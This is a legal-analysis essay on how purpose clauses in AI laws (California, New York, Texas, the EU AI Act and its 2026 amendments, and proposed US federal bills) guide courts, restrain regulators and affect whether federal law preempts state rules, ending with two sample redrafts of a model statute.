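
California's SB 53 of 2025 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It has no section headed "purpose", but its first section contains findings about AI's potential to benefit medicine, wildfire prevention and the state's economy, and its potential to cause catastrophes. The section also states an intent to create more transparency and says that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. The findings come after the enacting clause, so Stack would count them. But they are not in the state's codes, so a lawyer could miss them, like the note in *Cooper*.

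A later section of SB 53 requires courts to construe the act liberally to give effect to its purposes. Since the act does not label its purposes, a court would have to draw them from the findings. The findings offer little support for reading a general duty of care into the act. In them, the legislature mentioned due care as something safety would need in addition to transparency, which suggests that it meant the act to supply only transparency. Courts also could not use liberal construction to lower the numerical thresholds in the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

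SB 896, a 2024 California law on the state's own use of generative AI, includes findings on the technology's benefits and risks. It requires agencies to tell people when they are communicating with generative AI about government services. The findings would matter only when it is unclear whether that duty applies, for example if an agency used AI to draft a letter that an official then edited heavily.

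New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 without a purpose clause. The text goes directly from the title to the definitions. The sponsors described their aims in a memorandum, as New York sponsors normally do, but the memorandum is legislative history, and a judge who distrusts it on that ground would have to infer the act's purpose from the duties it imposes.

Canada's draft would have given judges a short and fairly specific purpose clause. Section 4 stated two purposes: to regulate international and interprovincial trade in AI systems through common requirements across Canada, and to prohibit conduct involving AI that may seriously harm individuals or their interests. It did not mention innovation. The clause was also supported by a definition, which few purpose clauses are. The next section defined harm to include psychological harm, damage to property and economic loss,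 so a company could not have argued, as in the chatbot dispute under the model statute, that the law concerned only bodily injuries.

### One harm under Texas and EU law

Suppose a companion chatbot praises a fifteen-year-old girl for eating less each day, and she becomes seriously ill. Neither the Texas act nor the EU AI Act mentions eating disorders.

Section 552.052 of the Texas act forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI in a manner that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to commit "physical self-harm, including suicide". Section 551.003's instruction to construe the act broadly gives a judge a good reason to include starvation, which is physical and which the girl does to herself, even though many people associate self-harm with cutting rather than dieting. But a broad reading can't remove the word "intentionally", so the state would still have to prove what the company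 intended. A company that designed its chatbot to keep users talking, and gave no thought to what they talked about, probably did not aim to encourage starvation.

Article 5 of the EU Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, among other things, if the objective "or the effect" is to materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". Article 1 lists health among the interests the Act protects, and a recital explains that the ban covers serious effects on psychological as well as physical health, and that the company need not have intended the harm. A European regulator would find it hard to decide whether the chatbot exploited the girl's age and distorted her behaviour, or merely agreed with what she already wanted to do.

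If the chatbot left her severely depressed but physically unharmed, the EU ban could still apply, but the claim in Texas would fail because of the word "physical". That word is in the Texas law's operative provision, where a narrow word limits a law far more reliably than it does in a purpose clause. The model statute had "physical" in its purpose clause and used the broader word "safety" in its operative provision.

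If the two purpose clauses were swapped, a Texas judge would have no instruction to read the act broadly and might well give "self-harm" its usual meaning, which would leave the girl who starved outside the ban. The Texas clause would change little in the EU, because "significant harm" is already broad enough to cover her. The Texas clause therefore affects the result more than Article 1 does, though the EU law protects the girl better.

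### The EU's 2026 amendments

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026 but left the purposes in Article 1(1) unchanged. Its only change to Article 1 is in the list of what the Act contains, where the measures to support innovation now also focus on "small mid-cap enterprises", companies slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized. Its larger changes are to the operative provisions.

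A new ban in the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or material depicting child sexual abuse. "Nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, had spread after the Act passed. The new recitals describe the ban as "pursuing the objectives" of the Act, and cite victims' dignity, privacy and psychological health. Those objectives had been in Article 1 since 2024, but a court could hardly have used them to ban the apps, because Article 5 lists the prohibited practices and nudification was not among them. The EU's lawmakers reached the same conclusion, finding an "urgent need for an explicit regulatory prohibition".

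The EU ban covers the sale of a system if the provider intends it to make such images, or if making them is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The Texas act also addresses illegal deepfakes, but section 552.057 applies only to someone who develops or distributes a system with the "sole intent" of producing them. If thousands of people used a general image generator to undress classmates in photos and millions used it for other things, its provider could violate the EU ban by failing to install filters. In Texas the provider would have an easy defence, even though the misuse is the kind of foreseeable risk that the purpose clause mentions.

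The omnibus also narrowed the Act's scope. AI systems can count as high-risk if they are safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. The new definition of a safety component covers only components whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety and, as before, those whose failure would endanger people or property. Software that sends lifts to busy floors to shorten waiting times would normally fall outside the definition, unless a fault could make a lift move with its doors open. According to the recitals, the old wording risked classifying more systems as high-risk than the Act's approach justified.

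Another change makes the Act's protective aims a condition of a legal power, as in the Anthropic statutes. A new paragraph in Article 2 lets the Commission relax certain duties for products that other EU safety laws already cover, but only where those laws protect health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well and the change "does not reduce the overall level of protection". The Commission must adopt these measures by 2 August 2027.

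The omnibus exempts AI in machinery from most of the Act and requires the Commission to add matching safety requirements to the EU's machinery rules by August 2028. The recitals call for a consistent level of protection, but people near an AI-controlled press could lose some protection if the Commission copies the requirements poorly.

The delay will probably affect people more than any of these changes. The duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and welfare now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the amendments because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the changes are "more cosmetic than real", since they mainly buy time.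 The unchanged purpose clause fits her view that lawmakers did not rethink the Act. The clause also gives no remedy to someone whom a hiring system treats unfairly before the duties apply, because a court can't use Article 1 to bring a duty into force early.

### Use by courts and regulators

No court appears to have relied on any of these purpose clauses to decide a case. The closest example from a regulator is the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the practices that Article 5 bans, in which the Commission said it interpreted the bans to achieve the Act's objectives of protecting rights and safety while promoting innovation. The guidelines don't bind courts, and they rely on the objectives as a whole without ranking them.

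This silence is partly due to timing. The Texas and Korean laws have been in force for less than a year, and the Korean government promised businesses a grace period of at least a year on fines. Most of the EU's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

The Texas act's enforcement rules will also keep many disputes out of court. Only the attorney general can sue under its prohibitions, and must first give the company sixty days to fix the problem. IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* quotes a lawyer who said that nobody yet knew how the attorney general would interpret the act, but that the office "has not been shy" about bringing cases over AI. The first broad interpretation of the act may therefore come in a letter from the attorney general to a company, which could decide that changing its product costs less than challenging the letter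 in court.

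## Whether AI statutes should state their purposes

Legislators drafting AI laws cannot yet learn from rulings on the purpose clauses of earlier AI laws, so they have to judge the value of such clauses from experience in other fields. That experience supports including them in some laws and omitting them from others. The most serious risk arises in federal systems, where one legislature's stated aims can override another's laws.

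### Guidance, restraint and entrenchment

A purpose clause helps a judge most when applying a general word to something the drafters never imagined. Suppose a 2027 law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and ten years later most people use an earpiece that listens all day and occasionally offers advice. It would be hard to tell from the word "chatbot" alone whether the law covers the earpiece. If the legislature stated that it wanted to stop people from mistaking machines for human beings, a judge would have a good reason to include an earpiece with a human voice.

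Judges can infer a statute's purpose without a purpose clause, as the House of Lords did in *Quintavalle*. But each judge must then decide how broadly to state it, and in *Brown & Williamson* two groups of justices did so differently for the same drug law. A purpose clause also doesn't help when a statute sets a numerical threshold. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill on catastrophic AI risks introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A dangerous model trained with half as many operations falls outside that definition, regardless of the bill's purpose.

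A stated purpose can also restrain a regulator when its leaders change, which may happen several times before Congress next amends an AI law. But under Stack's canon, the purpose restrains new leaders only if it points in one direction. If a clause names both protection and innovation, new leaders can cite whichever they prefer, as successive FCC majorities did with internet access.

Stack therefore advises drafters to ask first whether the coalition passing the law wants to make it harder for later courts and agencies to change course. The more it wants this, the more reason it has to state purposes and to make them fairly specific. He suspects that Congress states purposes more often when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, but nobody has tested this.

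A purpose clause entrenches mistakes as well as good policy. A legislature writing an AI law in 2019 might have named biased hiring software and self-driving cars as its concerns and left out chatbots that people treat as friends. Legislators can reduce this risk by naming the harm they want to prevent rather than the technology, or by requiring a review after a few years.

Writing a purpose clause may also improve a bill before it passes. Stack mentions a suggestion from Britain that drafters who write the purpose early produce better operative provisions because they have the purpose in mind. He doubts that this is always true in Congress, where arguing over aims might make disagreements worse. A legislature could get this benefit even if it deleted the clause before the final vote.

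### What drafters say against purpose clauses

American drafting manuals mostly advise against purpose clauses. Stack quotes the 1995 manual of the House drafting office, which describes findings and purposes as matters "more appropriately and safely dealt with in the committee report". Shobe cites a 1997 Senate manual that gives similar advice. Other drafting guides allow exceptions. In his, Donald Hirsch accepts findings and purposes in a bill that depends on Congress's power over interstate commerce, where they may help show that the power covers the subject. Reed Dickerson accepts a purpose clause where a bill has "a pervasive uncertainty" that the drafter cannot remove from the operative provisions. Many AI bills fit Dickerson's exception, since their drafters are often unsure what "artificial intelligence" will include in five years.

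The advice to state a law's purpose in committee reports made more sense when most judges read them. A textualist judge may give no weight to a purpose that Congress states only in a report.

*Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013), a survey by Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman, helps explain why the advice has lasted. They asked 171 questions of 137 congressional staff with drafting duties, from both parties and both chambers. The staff regarded legislative history as the most important guide to a statute after its text. Stack notes that they knew little about many of the rules judges use to interpret statutes. Staff who expect judges to read the committee report have little reason to insist on a purpose clause. The survey is more than a decade old and records what staff believed, which may differ from what they did, but it suggests that Congress and the Supreme Court have different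 ideas about where a law's purpose should be stated.

Large majorities of the staff also blamed unclear wording on lack of time and the need for consensus. Both pressures affect purpose clauses too, and help explain why so many AI laws list protection and innovation side by side. Such a list rarely settles a dispute, but its defenders can reply that legislators who disagree about how to rank these aims may pass no law at all if they try. LawAI, a legal research group, recounts how the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte looked for months for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws. Lori Trahan finally joined him, partly because of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cyberattacks. A clause that ranked uniform rules above safety, or the reverse, could have ended that partnership.

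Another objection is that purpose clauses invite litigation, because every extra sentence gives lawyers something to cite. Texas's instruction to construe its AI act broadly could help both a regulator and a defendant. But two courts disagreed about what the supply chain statutes covered even though those statutes had no general purpose clause. Neither Stack nor Shobe measured whether laws with purpose clauses produce more lawsuits than similar laws without them, so the objection remains a plausible guess.

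A narrow purpose clause can also defeat protection that people later need. Senator Ted Cruz has been negotiating an AI bill that he describes as concerned with catastrophic biological or nuclear threats (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If the purpose clause named only those threats, the developer of a model that could shut down a power grid might argue that the law did not concern cyberattacks. Under the prefatory-materials canon, a narrow clause can't override a clear operative provision, but drafters can't count on their provisions being clear. They would do better to state the harm in general terms, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, and give biological and nuclear weapons as examples.

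### How a federal purpose can displace state law

In the United States, a broad aim in a federal statute creates a different problem, because it can help displace state laws that no provision of the statute mentions. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, and Congress can preempt state laws expressly. Courts also find preemption where nobody could obey both laws, and where a state law stands in the way of what Congress wanted to achieve, which is called obstacle preemption. To apply obstacle preemption, a court identifies the purposes of the federal law and the method Congress chose to pursue them, then asks whether the state law interferes too much with either. A purpose clause can supply the purposes used in that test.

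The test comes from *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941). In 1939 Pennsylvania required foreigners aged eighteen or over to register every year, pay a dollar and carry an identity card. A year later Congress created a national register, which required a single registration and no card. A foreigner could have obeyed both laws, but the Supreme Court blocked Pennsylvania's as an obstacle to "the full purposes and objectives of Congress". Identity cards had long been among the most disputed features of registration bills, and partly for that reason Justice Black concluded that Congress wanted one national system that would spare law-abiding foreigners from police surveillance. Justice Stone, writing for three dissenters, warned against taking power from the states through vague inferences about what Congress might have intended.

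In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a suit was preempted because it conflicted with an agency's purpose. Alexis Geier had driven a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree. The car had seat belts but no air bag, and she sued Honda for negligent design. The federal statute had a savings clause, a provision that preserves other law, which stated that meeting a federal car safety standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law". Justice Breyer, writing for a majority of five, held that this clause kept her suit outside the statute's express preemption provision but did not stop obstacle preemption. The Department of Transportation had deliberately let manufacturers choose between air bags and other devices and had phased in the requirement, in order to lower costs, gain experience and avoid a public backlash. A jury verdict requiring an air bag in every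 such car would have removed that choice.

The purpose clause in the federal car safety statute stated the aim of reducing accidents, deaths and injuries. That arguably favoured Geier, but the majority gave more weight to the department's reasons for its regulation. Justice Stevens, dissenting, objected that an agency's commentary should not displace state law. *Geier* shows legislators that a protective purpose and an ordinary savings clause may not together preserve state claims.

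The Supreme Court was more cautious in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost her forearm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug by a risky method. She argued that the label should have carried a stronger warning, and the manufacturer replied that the FDA had approved the label. The Court upheld her award. It read Congress's purpose as protecting consumers, and noted that Congress had expressly preempted some state requirements for medical devices in 1976 but had not done so for prescription drugs. It also gave no weight to an FDA statement in favour of preemption, which the agency had issued without first inviting comments on the question. Justice Thomas agreed with the result but rejected obstacle preemption altogether, because it let judges strike down state laws based on "generalized notions of congressional purposes" that Congress had not put in the text.

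State limits on a technology have sometimes survived even when a federal statute lists promoting that technology among its aims. The Atomic Energy Act's stated purposes include developing nuclear power for peaceful uses. In 1983 the Supreme Court still upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants, accepting that Congress wanted to promote nuclear power, but not regardless of the consequences. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), a company that wanted to mine the country's largest known uranium deposit argued that Virginia's ban on uranium mining upset the balance Congress had struck between the benefits and dangers of nuclear energy. The company lost six to three. Justice Gorsuch, writing for himself and two others, said that "some brooding federal interest" should never be enough for preemption. Three other justices agreed with the result on narrower grounds.

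An enacted purpose clause addresses part of Thomas and Gorsuch's complaint, since they could not dismiss it as a judge's invention. They might still hold that a purpose clause requires nothing and so cannot conflict with a state law. Justices who accept *Hines* would probably give an enacted purpose more weight than an inferred one. A helpful clause therefore improves a company's chances of escaping a state AI law before either group.

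### The federal bills of 2026

Obernolte and Trahan produced two texts in 2026, and neither has a purpose clause. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June, goes straight from its short title to its first set of rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bill developed from part of that draft, goes straight from its short title to its definitions. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before a House committee. The sponsors stated their aims elsewhere. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Obernolte describes the June draft as promoting innovation, protecting Americans and keeping the United States ahead in AI.

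Both texts would expressly preempt some state laws. The June draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but preserve laws on how people use or deploy AI, laws of general application and common-law remedies. Rep. Lori Trahan's office said the draft would displace California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, as well as the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act is narrower. According to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for incident reporting, independent audits and verification, and transparency about catastrophic risk. It would also preserve laws protecting minors.

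These proposals are more modest than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*), but they still drew strong objections. Brad Carson of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the June draft would turn a floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling".

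How strictly states may regulate AI under a federal statute could depend on the statute's purpose clause. Suppose Massachusetts forbids companies to release a model that gives working instructions for making a nerve agent. As the summary describes it, the FRONTIER Act would not expressly preempt this ban, because the ban demands no disclosure, audit or report. A company could still argue that the ban is an obstacle to the Act's purpose, because the bill measures a developer's safeguards by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and Massachusetts has ignored the benefits. The mining company in *Virginia Uranium* made a similar argument about balancing benefits and risks, and lost.

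Suppose the bill also had a purpose clause based on the sponsors' own explanation. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports that they want uniform national standards "to avoid a patchwork of state regulations". Fifty different bans on releasing models would be such a patchwork, so the company could cite the statute's own text. Its argument would be weaker if the clause applied only to standards on transparency, audits, reporting and risk assessment, as the sponsors' explanation did, but many drafters would be tempted to shorten the clause by leaving out that limit.

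Lawsuits for compensation raise the *Geier* problem. If hackers use a model to shut down a hospital, patients might sue its developer under general state law, which the FRONTIER Act would preserve. The developer could reply that a licensed verification organisation had judged its safeguards acceptable and that a jury should not overrule that judgment. Two features of the bill favour the patients. The federal rules on safety frameworks would be "minimum requirements", which suggests states may expect more. The bill also protects verification organisations from most lawsuits, while the summary lists no such protection for developers. In *Wyeth*, the Court drew a similar inference from Congress's different treatment of devices and drugs.

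The preemption section in the June draft would lapse after three years, but a purpose clause about national uniformity would remain unless Congress gave it an expiry date too. A company could then claim, after that date, that new state laws still obstructed a permanent federal aim. Courts should probably reject that claim, because the expiry date is good evidence that Congress meant to return the power to the states, but the states might have to spend years in court to win that ruling.

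The Senate negotiators had published no text by mid-September. According to Stan, their draft would override state AI laws, require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of models it judges unsafe. If the draft's purpose clause mentioned only preventing catastrophes, it would give little support to obstacle arguments against state laws on deepfakes or hiring software, since those laws don't make catastrophes harder to prevent. Any wider effect on state law would have to come from the express preemption section, where legislators can see and bargain over it.

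The White House has proposed a far more preemptive purpose. It wants Congress to replace unduly burdensome state AI laws with a minimally burdensome national standard, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Almost any state AI law adds some burden, so a company could argue that almost any of them is an obstacle to that purpose. The White House would also preserve general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, but after *Geier* a provision preserving them might not defeat an obstacle argument.

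The draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* shows how a statement of opinion can work like a purpose clause. Section 2 would express the "sense of Congress" that tort law suits fast-changing AI better than "static regulations or licensure". Congress normally uses such a section to state a view without creating a legal duty. But if a state required AI developers to obtain licences, the developers' lawyers would surely quote the section as proof of federal policy. People injured by AI could also quote it to defend their right to sue.

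### National rules under the EU AI Act

European lawyers similarly ask whether the AI Act leaves member states room for stricter rules. Member states cannot adopt stricter rules on a subject that an EU law harmonises exhaustively. Courts consider the law's objectives when they decide how far the harmonisation goes, much as American courts look for the purposes of Congress.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the Act could block national policies. The 2021 draft covered a very wide range of AI systems but imposed serious duties on only a few, so if it harmonised everything within its scope, member states could not regulate the rest. The opposing view is that the Act is exhaustive only on the matters it actually regulates, such as the documents a provider must prepare before selling a high-risk system.

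Article 1 of the EU AI Act leaves unclear whether member states may add their own rules. Its aim of improving the internal market favours a single set of rules, but its aim of ensuring a "high level of protection" favours allowing additional national ones. The first recital is more direct than most American purpose clauses, since it bars national restrictions that the Act does not authorise, but a court would have to find support for that bar in the Act's articles.

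Italy's 2025 AI law, which requires a parent's consent before a child under fourteen uses AI, could test the point. A chatbot company might call this an unauthorised restriction on a system that may lawfully be sold throughout the EU. Italy would answer that it is regulating the care of children, not AI products. The outcome would be much easier to predict if the EU's AI Act had an article listing the national rules it does not override, as the FRONTIER Act would for the rules of American states.

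### Drafting choices

Legislators can combine several ways of stating a purpose or doing without one.

| Choice | Main benefit | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One aim | Clear guidance | May exclude harms that matter later | Japan's AI Promotion Act |
| Several unranked aims | Easier to agree on | Each side can cite one | EU AI Act |
| Ranked aims | Settles some conflicts | Legislators must agree on the order | None of the AI laws compared earlier |
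| A rule telling courts how to use the clause | Reduces disputes about its weight | Can help defendants too | Texas AI act |
| A purpose test inside a power | Binds the agency directly | Does not make the agency act | FRONTIER Act, emergency orders |
| A savings clause | Preserves other laws | May not stop obstacle preemption | Federal car safety statute |
| Precise definitions and no purpose clause | Predictable | Goes out of date | FRONTIER Act, computing threshold |

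Legislators rank a statute's purposes less often than they should. England's Children Act 1989 makes the child's welfare the "paramount consideration" when a court decides questions about a child's upbringing. An AI law could similarly make protection from serious injury paramount and let regulators weigh innovation only when choosing between equally protective rules. That ranking would help a judge far more than a long list of aims. Legislators presumably avoid ranking because it would expose the disagreement that the list is meant to hide.

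A purpose test that governs how an official uses a power, like the one in the supply chain statutes, works best when the power is broad enough to meet the test. Under section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act, a new official in the Commerce Department may raise the thresholds that decide which models and companies the bill covers. Each threshold must be the one "best calculated to ensure" that the bill covers developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leaves out the others. The official must also consider advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. Greater efficiency may let companies train dangerous models with less computing power, which would be a reason to lower the computing threshold, but the official may only raise it. After *Comcast*, a court could hardly infer a power to lower it from the test's purpose.

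Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary of commerce suspend work on a model or its release after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A final order must come with a written statement of the facts and reasons behind the finding. The bill defines catastrophic risk by kinds of conduct and by thresholds of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. A court reviewing an order could therefore compare the secretary's evidence with the definition. If the Senate bill let officials block models just for being "unsafe", a court might need a purpose clause to work out what that word covered.

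Savings clauses need equally careful wording. Section 601(c)(1) of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 provides that the Act does not supersede state law "unless expressly so provided". This seems to rule out obstacle preemption, but federal appeals courts have disagreed about its effect. In lawsuits over radiation from mobile phones, one court cited the clause in 2005 as a reason not to read the Act's goals broadly, while another held in 2010 that it did not prevent ordinary conflict preemption. A drafter who wants to preserve state law should explicitly mention implied preemption and the federal statute's purposes.

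### Two redrafts of the model statute

The Automated Products Act caused trouble because its purpose clause referred to "physical injury" and its operative provision to "safety". One solution is to write a better purpose clause and tell courts how to use it:

> **Section 1.** (a) The purpose of this Act is to protect people from physical and psychological injury caused by automated products.
>
> (b) If a provision has more than one reasonable meaning, a court shall choose the one that best protects people from such injury.
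>
> (c) Neither this Act nor its purpose displaces a state law, expressly or by implication, unless it is impossible to obey both this Act and the state law.
>
> **Section 2.** The Authority may set safety standards for automated products.

The other is to remove the purpose clause and put its work into definitions and a condition on the power:

> **Section 1.** "Automated product" means a machine or computer program that performs tasks without a person directing each step. "Injury" means bodily injury or a mental illness that doctors recognise. **Section 2.** The Authority may set a standard for an automated product if it finds in writing, on published evidence, that the standard is likely to reduce injuries caused by the product. **Section 3.** This Act does not displace a state law, expressly or by implication, unless it is impossible to obey both.

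Either version lets the Authority limit the length of chatbot conversations if long ones worsen depression. Under the purpose-clause version, the company can no longer argue that the Act concerns only bodily harm. Under the definitions version, the lawsuit would be about whether the evidence shows that long conversations cause depression and that shorter ones would help. If the Authority could show only that heavy users felt lonely, the definitions version would not support the limit, because loneliness is not an illness. The purpose-clause version might, since a judge could call severe loneliness a psychological injury and section 1(b) favours the protective reading.

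The purpose-clause version also works better in unforeseen cases. For example, an operator in another country might steer a warehouse robot by video link, and the robot might run over a worker when the connection fails. A judge could reasonably treat the robot as "automated", and section 1(b) would support that reading. The definitions version excludes the robot if the operator directs each step, even though the worker's injury is the same.

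The definitions version protects better against misuse of the power. If the Authority wanted to limit chatbots because they were taking business from human counsellors, it could not make the finding that section 2 requires. Under the purpose-clause version, a challenger would have to persuade a court that "safety standards" excludes measures adopted for that reason. But neither section 2 obliges the Authority to act. If new leaders repealed every standard, the purpose clause would give injured people an argument, under Stack's canon, that the repeal defeated the Act's aim. The condition in the definitions version applies only when the Authority sets a standard, so a legislature worried that the Authority would do nothing would have to replace "may" with "shall" and add a deadline.

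Both versions would also let a state ban companion chatbots for children under sixteen, because a company can obey both the ban and the federal standards. This protection for state law would matter more if Congress later added "and to promote the growth of the automated products industry" to the purpose clause. The company could then argue that a ban on selling to millions of children obstructed the new purpose, and the state's best defense would be section 1(c).
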